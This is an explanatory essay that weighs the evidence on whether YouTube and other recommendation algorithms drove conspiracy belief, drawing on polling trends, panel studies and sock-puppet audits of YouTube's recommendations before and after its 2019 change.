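# Did recommendation algorithms cause conspiracy belief, and what does that predict for AI persuasion?

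## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A recommendation system is software that chooses and orders what a user sees on a platform, usually by predicting what they will watch or engage with. YouTube's home page, Facebook's feed and TikTok's video stream all use one. Since about 2018, many journalists, researchers and politicians have held that these systems lead ordinary people into conspiracy theories, which are claims that a secret plot by powerful people is behind an event or state of affairs. Some conspiracy theories turn out to be true, but most of those in this dispute, such as the claims that nobody landed on the moon or that NASA is hiding a flat earth, have very little evidence to support them.

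People often describe the process as a rabbit hole, in which a user who keeps following recommendations reaches narrower and more extreme material. YouTube has attracted much of the criticism. Neal Mohan, then its head of product, said at a trade show in 2018 that recommendations account for at least 70% of the time people spend watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* applied that share to the company's figure of a billion hours a day and got 700 million hours. The number describes how people get to videos. Much of the dispute depends on what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing, which the number doesn't measure. A similar dispute has now begun over chatbots, which can argue with each user separately.

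### How a recommendation system works

A large platform holds far more content than anyone could look through, so its software narrows the selection in stages. A guide to feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, describes three that the major platforms share. First, the software picks candidates, such as posts from accounts the user follows or videos similar to ones the user has watched. A statistical model then scores each candidate by predicting what the user would do if it appeared. Finally, the software assembles the feed, mostly in order of score, adjusting for variety and inserting advertisements.

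X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code to show the scoring step. According to the documentation that X (2026) released, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will like a post, reply to it, repost it, click on it and so on. The software adds these up with a weight on each:

Final score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. As an invented example, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 5 and a report −50. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A provocative post with chances of 4%, 8% and 0.2% scores 0.04 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.34, so it ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it. Whether a post is true isn't part of the calculation unless the company adds a term or filter for it.

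YouTube has several times changed what its recommendation system predicts. According to Cristos Goodrow, who spent over a decade building the system, the site ranked videos by popularity in 2008. It later relied on clicks, found that people often clicked on videos they did not then watch, and added watch time in 2012. It has since asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given. The system also compares viewers, so if people who like the same tennis videos as you also watch jazz, it may recommend jazz to you.

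What a user does next becomes data for later predictions. If someone watches a moon-hoax video to the end, the algorithm predicts a higher value for showing another one to him and a slightly higher value for showing one to people with similar histories. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, therefore argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that the algorithm and human nature produce rabbit holes together, and that it is a mistake to blame either alone. He also thinks researchers are not close to observing the whole feedback loop.

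YouTube's recommendation system also keeps changing. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's Gemini language model that now helps pick the candidate videos. Engineers trained it on viewing histories and clicks, and it generates short codes for the videos a person is likely to choose next. Its recommendations of long videos cover 2.6 times as many different titles as the older model's did, so more niche material reaches viewers. That material need not be conspiratorial, and the paper's results concern engagement and satisfaction rather than belief. Still, a finding about YouTube in 2018 may not hold today.

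### Where the claim came from

Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer, worked at Google for three years, including several months with the engineers who worked on YouTube's recommendations. Google fired him in 2013, citing his performance; he says it was because he had pressed for changes. He told Paul Lewis that "watch time was the priority" in a February 2018 Guardian article that brought his criticism to a wide audience.

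In 2016 Chaslot wrote a program that searched YouTube for a phrase, opened a video and followed the "up next" suggestions through several layers. It did this thousands of times, with no viewing history. When it started from the query "who is Michelle Obama?", most of the recommended videos said that she was a man. More than 80% of the recommended videos it found about the pope called him evil, satanic or the Antichrist. Chaslot told MIT Technology Review (2018) that searches such as "vaccines facts" and "global warming" also led towards conspiracy or anti-science videos. Lewis and a colleague watched 1,000 of the videos that YouTube had recommended most to the program before the 2016 election, and judged that 551 favoured Donald Trump and 92 favoured Hillary Clinton. YouTube rejected the method and said its system reflected what people search for, what videos exist and what people choose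 to watch.

That reply has some merit. If most of the uploads on a topic are hoaxes, a random selection of them would also be mostly hoaxes, and Chaslot's program had no human viewer who might have closed the tab. Lewis did see private traffic data from actual viewers, but only from one channel owner, Gary Franchi, whose channel had spread a video with a fabricated rape accusation against Bill Clinton. Recommendations were the largest source of traffic for that video, which drew 2.4 million views in the month before the election, and for all but one of the other videos whose data Franchi shared.

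A month later, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2018) gave the idea its best-known form in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. She had been watching Trump rallies to check quotations when YouTube began recommending white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she watched Clinton and Bernie Sanders from another account, it soon recommended videos that blamed the US government for the September 11 attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to ones about veganism, and videos about jogging led to ones about ultramarathons. She argued that YouTube recommends increasingly extreme videos because they keep people watching longer, and Google makes its money by selling attention. She acknowledged that good data was scarce and relied on Chaslot for what was available.

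Goodrow disputes the premise, writing that YouTube has no evidence that such content is more engaging on average, and that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after the company demoted salacious and tabloid videos. But both points are about users as a whole, and the software ranks videos for each person separately. A video that bores or disgusts nearly everybody can still top the list for the few people who would watch it for hours.

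Many people remember the case of Caleb Cain, a 26-year-old from West Virginia whom Kevin Roose profiled in The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). Cain had drifted from liberal politics into the far right and out again. He gave Roose a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches, which is much better evidence than most such stories have. Roose traces the shift to late 2014, when Cain was a broke and depressed college dropout who had grown up browsing the message board 4chan, and YouTube recommended a self-help video by the talk show host Stefan Molyneux. The log starts in 2015, so the account of that first step relies on memory. By 2016 Cain was watching nearly 4,000 videos a year, and far-right channels made up most of his media diet. In 2018 videos by left-wing creators began to appear among his recommendations, and they helped change his mind. YouTube's recommendations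 seem to have pushed him in both directions, and nobody can say where he would have ended up without them.

Roose also reported a change in the software that fits Tufekci's suspicion. Google's engineers had added reinforcement learning, which optimized for a viewer's engagement over time instead of the next click. One of them, Minmin Chen, said in a talk that it could "lead the users toward a different state". A YouTube spokesman responded that the change was meant to make recommendations more accurate by correcting a bias towards popular videos.

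### YouTube's change of January 2019

YouTube had already announced, on 25 January 2019, that it would recommend less "borderline content". The term covered videos that come close to breaking YouTube's rules, along with some harmful misinformation. YouTube's examples were miracle cures, a flat earth and false claims about September 11. Kevin Kelleher (2019), in *Up Next*, reported for Fortune that the announcement came a day after BuzzFeed published a feature on where the "up next" queue led. The change would affect less than 1% of videos and begin in the United States. The videos stayed up, and subscribers and people who searched for them could still find them. To sort the videos, paid or expert evaluators judge a sample, with up to nine opinions on each, and a model extends their judgments to the rest.

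YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (June 2019) reported that US watch time of this content from recommendations had fallen by over 50%. Its *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019) reported an average fall of 70%, this time counting only recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. The second figure compares four weeks in September and October with January, so it also includes the effects of anything else that changed in those months. YouTube itself decided what counted as this content, and it gave percentages but not hours watched.

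Still, the 70% fall in watch time from recommendations shows that before 2019 they did deliver borderline content and people did watch it. The company was vague about how much, saying only that such content made up a fraction of 1% of US viewing, less than meditation videos. If the share were half a percent worldwide, it would still come to five million of the billion hours watched each day. The figures cannot show whether viewers found the same videos by another route, or believed less afterwards.

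The change also complicates research, because studies that use data from after January 2019 examine a system the company had already altered in response to the complaint. Even if they find no harm, the earlier system could still have caused some.

### The causal chain

For recommendations to have caused conspiracy belief, the system must show a fair number of people more conspiracy content than they would otherwise have found, they must watch it, watching must raise their belief, and the belief must last. The economics writer Noah Smith set out a similar test for far-right radicalization in *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*, on his blog Noahpinion. He asked for evidence that the algorithm leads people to extremist videos, that many of the viewers were not interested beforehand, and that watching radicalizes them. He thought researchers had found little evidence of any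 of these. He did not include whether the effect lasts, which matters a good deal for opinions that someone picks up in an evening.

For recommendations to cause lasting conspiracy belief, they must show people videos they would not otherwise have seen, and those people must watch the videos, be persuaded by them and stay persuaded. Suppose YouTube recommends moon-hoax videos to Marta, an invented viewer who likes space documentaries. If she already subscribes to two moon-hoax channels and her brother sends her the rest, she may watch the recommended videos and become convinced for good, but the recommendations have added nothing because she would have seen much the same videos anyway. Without the brother and the subscriptions, the videos are new to her, but she may scroll past them even though they would have persuaded her permanently. She may also watch for an hour as entertainment and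 remain just as sure that Neil Armstrong walked on the moon. Or a video may persuade her, so that the next morning she tells a pollster the shadows in the photographs look wrong, but by spring she has forgotten the shadows and gives the answer she would have given before she watched it.

The proportion of people who end up with a lasting belief is the product of the proportions who continue at each step after a recommendation. Suppose an algorithm recommends a hoax video to 1,000 people who would not otherwise have come across it. If 100 of them watch it, ten come to believe it and two still believe it six months later, someone who counts recommendations will report 1,000 and someone who counts lasting converts will report two, and both counts will be correct.

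How much the system adds also depends on what "otherwise" means. Marta's alternative might be YouTube with no recommendations, a feed in date order, a search engine, or her brother. Researchers call an explanation demand-side if people find conspiracy videos because they already want them, as the Marta who subscribes does, and supply-side if the amount, quality or placement of the videos drives what people come to believe.

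### Four claims that often pass for one

In public debate, people conflate four claims about recommendation algorithms: that they recommend conspiracy content, that they increase how much of it people consume, that they increase conspiracy belief among those people, and that they increase it across society. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next, and each needs a different kind of study.

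Researchers can test what a system recommends by auditing it from outside, recording what it offers under set conditions. They often use sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand warn in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems* that valid results depend on many choices of method, each with drawbacks. Sock puppets have no tastes or beliefs, so even a perfect audit can measure only what the platform shows, not how people respond to it.

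Measuring consumption requires records of what real people watched. The Anti-Defamation League, an American anti-hate organization, published a study that combined browser records with survey answers to find out who watches extremist channels and what part recommendations play. But a watch history alone can't separate what the user wanted from what the platform supplied, as Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* explains. To separate the two, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) compared real users with bots in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Each bot copies a real user's history up to some point and then only follows recommendations, which shows what the system alone would have served.

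To test whether recommendations change belief, researchers have to assign people at random to different feeds or videos, measure what they believe before and after, and ask again weeks later. Without random assignment, they can't tell which way the cause runs. Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 Americans twice, a year apart, and collected their YouTube histories in between. They had enough viewing data for 52 people whose attitudes had become markedly more extreme and 286 whose attitudes had held steady. The 52 watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance than the videos the 286 watched. The videos may have changed them, or they may have picked angrier videos because they were already changing. The anger in their viewing fell over the year, which does not support the rabbit-hole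 explanation.

Measuring belief across society requires surveys that ask comparable samples the same questions over many years, ideally starting before platforms ranked their feeds. Such surveys can't isolate a cause, because too much else changes over a decade, but they can limit the possible explanations. If belief in a theory has not risen, recommendations can have increased it only if something also reduced it by about as much. That could be the recommendations themselves, which may draw some viewers into the theory and, as with Cain, lead others back out.

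### Partisanship, extremism and conspiracy belief

None of Chaslot, Tufekci, Roose or YouTube measured whether people came to believe a conspiracy theory. Chaslot counted conspiracy videos among recommendations, and Lewis's tally of election videos measured partisanship, or attachment to one political side. Roose wrote about extremism, meaning radical ideology or support for breaking the law in its name. YouTube's borderline category includes fake cures that involve no conspiracy.

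These outcomes overlap, but a person can have one without the others. Cain took up much of the far right's politics but, by his own account, never accepted Holocaust denial. Many loyal party voters reject conspiracy theories, and someone who thinks the moon landings were faked may not vote. Chandio and Nithyanand asked people whether they would support an organization that fights for their beliefs on an issue such as abortion even if it sometimes turned to violence, and a person could say yes without believing in any conspiracy. So if an experiment finds that a new feed doesn't make viewers more right-wing, we still learn little about whether that feed would make them doubt the moon landings.

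## Has belief in conspiracy theories risen since algorithms began ranking feeds?

*Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) looked for a rise in belief and found none. It is one of the few studies in this dispute to measure belief itself, by asking people whether they agreed with particular theories. In national polls, however, 59% of Americans said that people were more likely to believe conspiracy theories than 25 years earlier, and about 77% blamed social media and the internet.

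### Old questions asked again

The team collected questions about conspiracy theories from past American polls and academic surveys, then asked new samples the same questions in the same words, mostly in May 2021. Of 37 theories, belief had risen by a statistically significant amount for six, fallen for 15 and stayed about level for 16. The team also tracked nine theories about COVID-19 and QAnon, a movement whose followers believe that Donald Trump is fighting a secret ring of child traffickers in government. None of the nine gained believers, although many journalists reported in 2020 that QAnon was spreading fast. In August 2019, 5% of Americans called themselves believers in QAnon, compared with 6% in May 2021.

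Some of these comparisons can't tell us much about algorithms. For 15 of the 37 theories, the first poll dates from 2019 or 2020, when ranked feeds had been around for years. Pollsters first asked about the other 22 between 1966 and 2013, so those polls come from before YouTube added watch time to its system in 2012, or from soon after. Of these 22 theories, five gained believers, eight stayed level and nine lost them. Here are eight examples from Uscinski and colleagues' data:

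| Claim | First poll | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The government faked the moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% |
| George Soros is plotting to control the government and the media | 19% (2011) | 26% |
| More than one person was behind President Kennedy's assassination | 50% (1966) | 56% |
| US officials planned the September 11 attacks | 19% (2011) | 19% |
| The government is hiding evidence of UFOs or alien visits | 49% (1996) | 50% |
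| Global warming is a hoax | 37% (2013) | 19% |
| A larger conspiracy killed Martin Luther King | 59% (1981) | 33% |
| Reagan's campaign made a deal with Iran to delay the release of hostages | 43% (1991) | 12% |

Many of the theories that lost the most support concern events that people have forgotten or are too young to remember. The team found that theories with a longer gap between polls tended to lose more support, so belief may have declined overall more because news stories faded than because Americans became less suspicious. But theories about the moon landings and Kennedy's death gained believers, even though those events are also old.

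The moon-landing figures best fit the complaint about YouTube, since the share of believers grew by two thirds. Part of that increase may come from a change in polling method, because most older polls used live interviewers and people may admit an odd belief more readily on a screen. That change would make belief in every theory seem to rise, so the many flat results are more convincing and the few increases less so.

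Comparing two polls can also miss rises and falls between them. Belief in a plot to kill Kennedy reached nearly 80% in the 1970s and later fell by 30 percentage points, according to *The Relationship Between Social Media Use and Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories* (Enders, Uscinski and colleagues, 2021). Tens of millions of people came to believe in this plot without a recommendation algorithm.

People can also agree with a conspiracy theory in a poll without having picked up the belief beforehand. In both 2011 and 2021, more than one in ten Americans agreed that the government was requiring compact fluorescent light bulbs because the light makes people more obedient. Researchers had invented that theory for a survey, and as far as Uscinski and colleagues know, it never spread among the public.

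The team's other surveys give similar results. In six European countries, they asked about six theories in 2016 and again in 2018. The share of believers rose in one of 35 comparisons (Holocaust denial in Sweden, from 1% to 3%) and fell in seven. Two years is a short time, though, and ranked feeds were already common in 2016. The paper's conclusion reports 13 increases for the United States and Europe together, but its tables show only seven for conspiracy theories.

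In the United States, the team also asked which of nine groups, such as corporations, Communists and Freemasons, were likely to be working in secret against everyone else. People picked an average of 2.56 groups in 2012 and 2.70 in 2020, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, eight surveys measured conspiracy thinking, a general tendency to explain events by secret plots. People rated how much they agreed with four claims, including that hidden plots control much of our lives. The average rose by 0.17 on a five-point scale between 2012 and 2016, then fell to slightly below its 2012 level by May 2021.

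More recent surveys show little sign of a rise either. For a master's thesis, *Investigating the Stability of Conspiracy Mentality versus Specific Conspiracy Belief*, Bale (2026) analysed 25 monthly surveys of 986 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Average agreement with 11 theories barely changed. The people who agreed most also changed their answers most, so the average was stable partly because many others rejected nearly every theory every month. In Romania, agreement that mpox vaccines were a plot to reduce the world's population fell between 2022 and 2025, according to *The Evolution of Monkeypox Vaccination Acceptance in Romania*. The pollster Change Research (2025) found that majorities of American voters believed some conspiracy theories, but a single poll can't show whether the number of believers is growing.

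### What a level trend can hide

If algorithms had turned a tenth of Americans into believers in the theories on Uscinski and colleagues' list, polls would very likely have detected it, but they could easily miss a smaller effect. Belief that water is fluoridated for sinister reasons rose by two percentage points between 2013 and 2021. That rise was too small to distinguish from chance, but 2% of American adults is about five million people.

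Something else may also have cancelled out an effect of the algorithms. In both 2011 and 2021, 19% of people believed that officials planned the September 11 attacks. Theories tend to lose support as they age, so without YouTube the figure might have dropped to, say, 14%, or it might have stayed at 19%. If it would have dropped to 14%, the videos kept 5% of the country believing.

Uscinski and colleagues could follow only theories that pollsters had asked about before. Their list omits the flat-earth theory, which YouTube gave as an example of borderline content, and the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election, which nobody could have polled on years earlier. They did compare support for newer and older theories when pollsters first asked about them, and found that the newer ones had less. But they found only ten suitable questions from before 2010, when pollsters probably asked about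 only the most famous theories. That would make the older theories look unusually popular.

Believers may become more dangerous even if their number stays level. Enders, Klofstad and Uscinski (2024) found that the correlation between conspiracy thinking and support for political violence tripled between 2012 and 2022, roughly the period in which average conspiracy thinking stayed flat. We can't infer the cause from the correlation alone. Believers could also have found each other online and begun to organize without any change in the number counted by polls. In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, the philosopher Dan Williams thinks that conspiracy theories now matter far more among political elites, especially Trump, even though there is little evidence that more of the public believes them.

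### Do heavy users of social media believe more?

In March 2020, Enders and colleagues asked 2,023 Americans about 15 conspiracy theories and about how often they used six platforms. The average person agreed with five of the theories. On every platform, more frequent users tended to agree with more theories, though the link was weakest for Facebook and more than twice as strong for the message boards 4chan and 8chan.

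The link depended on how prone people were to conspiracy thinking in general, which the team scored from 1 to 5. Their statistical model, which also accounts for age, education, party and other traits, gives this formula:

Extra theories believed per step of social media use = −0.75 + 0.49 × conspiracy thinking

A step is one point on a five-point scale from not using the platforms to using them every day. For people with the top score of 5, each step goes with about 1.7 more theories. For people with the lowest score of 1, the formula gives −0.26, but the team found no real relationship at low scores. A second survey of 1,040 people in June 2020, mostly about COVID-19, showed the same pattern.

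Social media may persuade only people who are already inclined to see plots, or such people may go there to look for them. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations. The analysis is also somewhat circular, because the questions on conspiracy thinking are about secret plots in general, and people's scores correlate at 0.71 with the number of specific theories they accept. If years of watching YouTube had made someone more suspicious of everything, the model would count that suspicion as part of their disposition, not as an effect of YouTube.

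*Information from social ties predicts conspiracy beliefs* (Ognyanova, Druckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,765 Americans taken within eight days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024. Of those who knew about the shooting, 53% had heard that it was faked, and 41% had heard that Democratic operatives had planned it. About half of those who had heard each theory had come across it on social media. Respondents' belief in a theory was 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 if they had heard it from people they knew, but it was no higher if they had heard it on social media. Some of the people who passed a theory on may have got it from a feed, though, and suspicious people may choose suspicious friends.

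### Following the same people over time

Panel studies give better evidence about cause because they survey the same people repeatedly, so researchers can compare each person's answers over time. If Marta is more suspicious than her brother and also watches more YouTube, a lasting difference in personality might explain both. That difference can't explain the change if she becomes more suspicious in the months after she starts watching more, although losing her job around then might.

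*A Panel Study on the Dynamics of Social Media Use* (2023), which surveyed 331 people in Chile three times, provides the strongest sign of an effect. When people used social media more than usual, their conspiracy thinking tended to be higher at the next survey, and the reverse was also true. So conspiracy thinking may be partly a product of media habits, not just a fixed trait. But the sample is small, and if the effect were large and common to most users in other countries, average conspiracy thinking in the United States should have risen during the 2010s, which it didn't.

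American panel studies have mostly measured belief in false claims in the news, rather than belief in conspiracy theories. Garrett (2019), in *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections*, surveyed voters three times during each of the 2012 and 2016 campaigns. In 2012, social media use slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama, especially among strong partisans, but not about his opponent. In 2016, it had no overall effect on false beliefs about campaign issues.

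Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, also recorded how long people spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram, so they did not have to rely on memory. They recorded this for 624 people around the 2020 election and 1,010 during the pandemic. More use was not associated with a significantly worse ability to tell true claims from false ones on any of the four platforms. This is good evidence against a large effect of social media as a whole. But the study counts an hour of cookery videos the same as an hour of moon-hoax videos, and only viewing records could show who watched which. The data also come from after YouTube's January 2019 change.

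### What else makes people believe

People with a general tendency to see plots believe more conspiracy theories. In May 2021, Americans in the top third for conspiracy thinking believed 14 of the theories that Uscinski and colleagues asked about, while those in the bottom third believed four. This doesn't explain why some people see plots everywhere. *On modeling the correlates of conspiracy thinking* tested 34 possible predictors on a survey of 2,015 Americans. Psychological predictors, such as narcissism and a habit of dividing the world into good and evil, worked much better than political or social ones, but all 34 together left much of the variation unexplained.

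People who distrust institutions have less reason to accept an official account. *From cooperation to conspiracy beliefs* reports on a panel in Japan that was surveyed every year from 2020 to 2024 and shrank from 2,000 people to 600. People who distrusted mainstream media at the start, or came to distrust it more, were more likely in 2024 to believe that governments, drug companies or scientists were concealing facts about vaccines. Once the researchers accounted for distrust, media use no longer predicted these beliefs. They do not call distrust the cause. Distrust and belief are hard to separate, since anyone who thinks scientists are hiding the dangers of vaccines already distrusts scientists.

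Party loyalty influences which theories people adopt. In March 2020, 27% of Americans agreed that Republicans had stolen the presidential elections of 2000, 2004 and 2016. By May 2021, a few months after a Democrat took office, 15% did.

Belief that Democrats stole the 2020 election from Trump is much more common among Republicans, whose candidate lost. Williams puts it at over 60% of Republicans, and says 30% to 40% of liberal voters believe in election fraud when their own party loses. If losing accounts for 30 to 40 points, something else has to explain the other 20 to 30. Williams points to the campaign by Trump and other Republican leaders to promote the claim. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, likewise argue that false claims often start with politicians and reach most of the public through mainstream news, especially television.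 In Bale's panel, drawn from three countries outside the US, average agreement that Democrats stole the election was only 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. People in those countries use the same platforms as Americans, but they have no party in the contest, and their feeds probably contained less about it.

Williams also argues that platforms use the same algorithm for liberals and conservatives, so algorithms can't easily explain why false beliefs are more common on the right. But the same algorithm gives different users different feeds, and it may well show more stolen-election posts to people who have clicked on them before. Still, there would have been far fewer of these posts if the president and his allies had not kept making the claim, and Republicans could also hear it outside social media. According to Williams, 57% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents regularly get news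 from Fox News.

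## Do recommendation systems steer viewers towards conspiracy content?

Unlike surveys, audits can show what a platform offers people. YouTube usually recommends many more conspiracy videos to accounts used to watch them, sometimes after only four videos. It recommends few to accounts used to watch other videos, and conspiracy videos remain a small share even after those accounts have followed its recommendations for 20 videos. Most of this evidence dates from after YouTube changed its recommendations in January 2019.

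### How a sock puppet audit works

Researchers first create accounts or open browsers with no history, which YouTube can still recognize by their cookies. Accounts are harder to get. *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms* (Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx, 2023) used ten SIM cards to pass Google's phone check. Google blocked each card after two or three accounts, and the study ended up with 20. Haroon and colleagues could run 100,000 sock puppets because none of them logged in.

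The software then trains each account by playing videos of a chosen kind, so that the platform infers an interest in them. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) trained each account on 40 videos, playing each one for up to 30 minutes. Haroon's team used 100 videos and played each for 30 seconds. Researchers skip this step when they want to know what a new user sees.

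Next, the software records the recommendations on the home page or beside the video that is playing. Those beside a video depend partly on that video, while those on the home page depend more on the account's history. To look for a rabbit hole, the software plays one of the recommended videos, often the top one, records the new list and repeats the process.

Researchers also have to decide which videos count as conspiracy content. Tomlein's team labelled 2,914 videos by hand. Researchers studying millions of recommendations have to train a program to do the labelling, and the program makes mistakes. Others label whole channels, so a harmless video from a conspiracy channel also counts as conspiracy content.

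The numbers mean little without comparison accounts that follow the same routine with ordinary videos. Researchers also need several copies of each account, because YouTube's recommendations vary for no visible reason. In Tomlein's trials, bots with identical instructions shared only about 70% of their recommendations.

Most audits have examined YouTube, largely because it once gave researchers an automated way to request the data they needed. It no longer does, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025).

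### Around YouTube's change of 2019

*A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) examined whether YouTube had kept its promise to recommend fewer conspiracy videos. Chaslot's earlier program had helped start the dispute. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, the team's software, which had no viewing history, opened the latest video from each of about 1,000 news and information channels and recorded the first 20 "watch next" recommendations. A program then estimated how likely each of the day's most recommended videos was to be conspiratorial.

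At the end of 2018, almost 10% of these recommendations were for conspiracy videos. The share fell steadily from April 2019 and reached 3% around the start of June. The team also calculated a weighted share, which counts recommendations beside popular videos more heavily because more people see them. It peaked at about 6% and also fell, but then rose again until it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the change.

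So the earlier system did offer conspiracy videos to viewers with no history of watching them. But some of the starting videos were conspiratorial, and these led to other conspiracy videos much more often than the rest. The figures also cover only news and information channels, so the 10% doesn't apply to someone watching music or football.

YouTube seems to have acted mostly against particular channels and topics. Ten channels supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. Faddoul and his co-authors found few recommendations for videos about a flat earth, miracle cures or September 11, the three examples in YouTube's announcement. YouTube still regularly recommended videos about alien pyramids, biblical prophecy and QAnon.

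Five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from under 0.5% of conspiracy recommendations to 25%. Part of this rise may come from errors by the program that labelled the videos. When it flagged a video, it was right 78% of the time, and viewers' comments made up nearly two thirds of the weight in its decision. An ordinary documentary about the moon could score highly if enough people who believe the landings were faked commented on it. The team corrected its totals for the program's average rate of false alarms, but that rate could be higher for some channels than for others.

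The program's mistakes matter less for the trend if it made them at a similar rate throughout. The team also reports that by the end of the study, YouTube was overall no longer recommending videos more conspiratorial than the one just watched. A viewer who started with a conspiracy video was still likely to be recommended another, but that is different from being led to steadily more conspiratorial videos.

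Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues looked for such a path in politics in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019). They used three groups of channels to measure political extremity, not conspiracy content. The mildest group was the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of academics and podcasters such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan. The "Alt-lite" are right-wing activists who deny supporting white supremacy but often entertain its ideas, and the alt-right supports it openly.

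The team collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019, again without viewing history. It then simulated five-step walks in which a viewer started at a channel in one group and picked each recommendation at random, in proportion to how often YouTube made it. When the simulation used YouTube's suggestions of related channels, about one in 25 walks that began at an Alt-lite channel reached an alt-right one. Fewer than one in 100 walks that began at a mainstream media channel reached even an Alt-lite one.

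Video recommendations almost never led to the alt-right. Only about one in 2,000 simulated walks from the Alt-lite got there, and the rate for a random viewer is probably lower, because the simulation ignored channels outside the team's list. Those channels supplied more than three quarters of the recommended videos, so a real viewer would have had many chances to leave for something else, although a few of the unlisted channels may also have been extreme.

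Ribeiro's team also tracked people through 72 million comments. Among those who had begun to comment lightly on alt-right channels by 2018, 23.3% had earlier commented only on the Alt-lite and 7.6% only on the Intellectual Dark Web. People were moving towards more extreme channels at a time when video recommendations seldom led to them. The team warns that YouTube may have promoted alt-right videos more in earlier years, and that it couldn't see personalized recommendations. The comments also don't show how people found the channels.

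### Accounts that already watch conspiracy videos

In May 2021 Schellingerhout and colleagues divided their 20 logged-in accounts into four groups of five. Each account in the first group watched 15 ordinary videos, and each in the second watched 15 conspiracy videos from a list. The third and fourth groups started in the same way as the second, then chose from YouTube's recommendations beside the video or on the home page, always taking the video most likely to be conspiratorial. After every video, the software recorded the top 20 recommendations on the home page.

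Over the whole experiment, the group that watched videos from the list got 3.8 times as many conspiracy recommendations as the group that watched ordinary videos. The ratio was 4.8 for accounts that chose from the recommendations beside the video and 6.3 for those that chose from the home page. A clear difference appeared after four to six videos. By the seventh, conspiracy videos made up 58% of the home page for the group choosing from it.

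This is strong evidence that YouTube's system amplified an account's interest in conspiracy theories soon after the account showed it, but much weaker evidence that the system creates the interest. The bots in the last two groups searched every list for the most conspiratorial video, as a keen believer might. The accounts that watched ordinary videos received some conspiracy recommendations (roughly 7 or 8%, judging from the ratios and including the program's errors), but the share didn't grow as they watched more.

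The accounts were also new and had no history of watching other topics. If Marta had spent ten years watching space documentaries and a month watching moon-hoax videos, YouTube would have had much more viewing history to base its recommendations on. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of other viewing history might explain why the recommendations changed so fast.

The results also depend on the conspiracy theory. In March 2021, Tomlein and colleagues ran ten bots on each of five topics and scored the top ten recommendations shown beside the videos. A score of 1 means every recommended video promotes the theory, and −1 means every one debunks it. Chemtrails, the third topic in the table, are aircraft trails that some people believe contain harmful chemicals added on purpose.

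| Topic of the videos watched | Score beside the first two videos | Score beside the last two of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Moon landings | −0.20 | −0.40 |

Only the changes for September 11 and vaccines were statistically significant. For September 11, the share of recommended videos that promoted the theory rose from 14% to 43%. For the moon landings, bots that had watched 40 hoax videos were recommended more debunking videos than at the start, though this could be due to chance. An audit of moon-landing videos alone would therefore have missed the serious problem with September 11 videos.

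Tomlein's team took its topics and much of its method from a mid-2019 audit by Hussein, Juneja and Mitra, which used 150 accounts. In that audit, the results for anti-vaccine videos differed from those for the other topics. After a bot had watched a series of anti-vaccine videos, 77% of the videos in the "up next" position debunked anti-vaccine claims and only 1% promoted them. YouTube could therefore recommend debunking videos to viewers who had shown an interest in a conspiracy theory.

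By March 2021, debunking videos filled only 19% of the "up next" positions, down from 77% in Hussein's audit, and promoting ones had risen to 11%. Tomlein's team suggests that new videos about COVID-19 may be responsible, in which case the recommendations could have got worse without any change to the algorithm. Hussein's bots watched 20 videos and Tomlein's watched 40, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

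Tomlein's bots then watched 40 debunking videos. For September 11, the share of recommendations promoting the conspiracy theory returned to 13%, about where it had started. Recommendations improved significantly for the other topics too, except for the moon landings, where most of the change had already happened. For the flat earth, the share of debunking videos rose from 16% to 48%.

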